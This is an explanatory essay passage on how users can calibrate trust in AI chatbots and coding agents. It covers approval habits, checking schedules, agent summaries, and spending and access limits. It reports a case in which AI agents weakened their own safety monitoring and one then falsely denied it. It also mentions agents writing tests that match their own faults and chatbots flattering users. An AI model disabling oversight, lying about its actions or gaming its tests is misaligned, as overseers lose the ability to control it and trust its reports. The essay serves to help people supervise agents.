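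Outsiders can test some of these aims. They could collect a thousand of a model's answers containing the phrase "fairly sure" in each of law, medicine and cooking, and count how many were right. If 90% were right in one subject and 60% in another, users would have no consistent way to interpret the phrase.

### What to permit and when to look

Unlike a chatbot's user, an agent's user often has to decide whether to trust a long series of steps. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a company's billing system to a new database, and the job takes six hours and several hundred steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing the first 100 steps without a mistake. Good agents fix many of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be much higher. But a developer who judges the agent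 by how sensible each step looks could still be badly wrong about the whole job.

She could approve every step. At ten seconds each, 200 requests would take her 33 minutes, and if nearly all of them are harmless, she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading them. The operators who stopped responding to alarms because most were false had the same problem.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

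Experienced users approve more of an agent's actions in advance than new users do, which suggests they trust it more, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests they trust it less. They probably supervise it differently. A new user who reads every request can stop a bad step by refusing it, while someone who has given permission in advance has to interrupt the agent. The figures can't show whether either group's trust is well calibrated, because that depends on whether people interrupted when something was going wrong. The groups may also differ because experienced users set harder tasks or liked the agent from the start.

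When to check an agent's work depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the agent might misunderstand the task at any point in the six hours, making the rest of its work useless. A misunderstanding wastes three hours on average if the developer checks only at the end, but half an hour if she checks every hour. At five minutes each, the five extra checks take 25 minutes and save an average of 150 minutes of the agent's time if it misunderstands the task. If she values the agent's time as much as her own, checking hourly is worthwhile when the chance of a misunderstanding is above about 17%.

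A developer who checks on an agent every hour can't stop a mistake that takes only a second. If the agent deletes the only copy of the customers' records at 10:05, the developer will find out at 11:00. The developer has to deal with that risk beforehand, through the permissions they give the agent.

### An agent's account of its own work

After six hours, the developer will probably read the agent's summary first, and she may not have time to read anything else. She can use it to decide what to check, but reading it shouldn't replace checking the work.

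In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence with the task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

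The reason for an agent's false denial matters a great deal to anyone trying to train better agents, but less to someone deciding how to treat the next report. The denial is equally misleading whether the agent planned to deceive or had a muddled record of its earlier steps.

When an agent denies doing something, the denial is evidence only to the extent that the agent would have answered differently if it had done it. Suppose agents weaken their monitoring in 2% of sessions and never claim to have done so when they haven't. If they admit it half the time, a denial lowers the probability from 2% to about 1%. If they always deny it, the probability stays at 2%. One known false denial shows that agents don't always admit it, but not how often they do, so nobody yet knows how much a denial should lower the probability.

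The cases also show a weakness in monitoring, the usual remedy. Monitoring lets a deployer supervise an agent without trusting its reports, but only if the agent can't change the monitoring. A log that the agent can edit is no more reliable than those reports. Since both agents treated ordinary instructions as permission, a written rule against changing the monitoring would protect it less than giving the agent an account without the access to do so.

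Much the same applies to smaller claims. If the developer reads in a summary that all the tests passed, she can have a separate system rerun them, which takes her almost no effort. She should also know who wrote the tests, because an agent that misread the task may write faulty code and then tests that expect the same fault.

### Calibrated trust, or tests and limits?

Chatbots and AI agents have so many uses that their need for users' trust varies widely, and it can change greatly within an hour even for the same product.

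| Use | What protects the user most |
|---|---|
| Rewriting an email that she will read before sending | Her own reading |
| Asking whether two medicines are safe together, with no pharmacist to ask | Calibrated trust |
| Writing code in a separate copy of a program | Tests, and the option of throwing the copy away |
| Booking a trip and paying for it | A spending limit and refundable tickets |
| Sorting a folder of confidential files | No access to email or the web |
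| Deciding whether to take a job abroad | Advice from several sources, or a trial period |

The question about medicines is most like the doctor's use of her diagnostic program, because a mistake could do harm and the user can't easily check the answer. Selective hedging and a source the user can read for herself, like the cited clues in the quiz tournament, would help her most. If the medicine can wait until she can ask a pharmacist in the morning, she hardly needs to trust the chatbot.

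When the agents have limits, users can ask about the worst an agent can do instead of how it usually behaves. If the payment card has a $300 limit, the user can lose at most $300 on bookings, whether she thinks the agent makes mistakes once in ten trips or once in a thousand. She still has to decide whether the agent is worth using, but a wrong estimate can't cost her much. A developer similarly limits the possible damage by letting an agent work on a copy of the billing system. Developers and mathematicians already handle much AI-written work this way, by testing the code or having a computer check the proof.

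A user can undo an agent's mistake in code or get her money back for a refundable ticket, but she can't undo the leak of a secret. To keep an agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong person, she has to limit which files and tools it can use. Those limits also make the agent less useful, because an agent that can't send email can't answer her messages. If she wants it to answer them, she can read each reply before it goes out or let the agent send replies unchecked. Letting it send them unchecked again requires calibrated trust, and she has less evidence for that trust than the doctor has, since she sees only the replies that somebody complains about.

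None of these remedies suits the job abroad well, because the user has no test to run and moving to another country is expensive to reverse. Benk and Sokol suggest that AI could help at three levels: choosing among the options, choosing a strategy for deciding, and identifying the goals and options. A chatbot that lists considerations she has overlooked requires less trust than one that recommends an answer, because she can usually tell whether a consideration matters to her. But she may be too quick to accept considerations that favour what she already wants, and a flattering chatbot will supply many of them.
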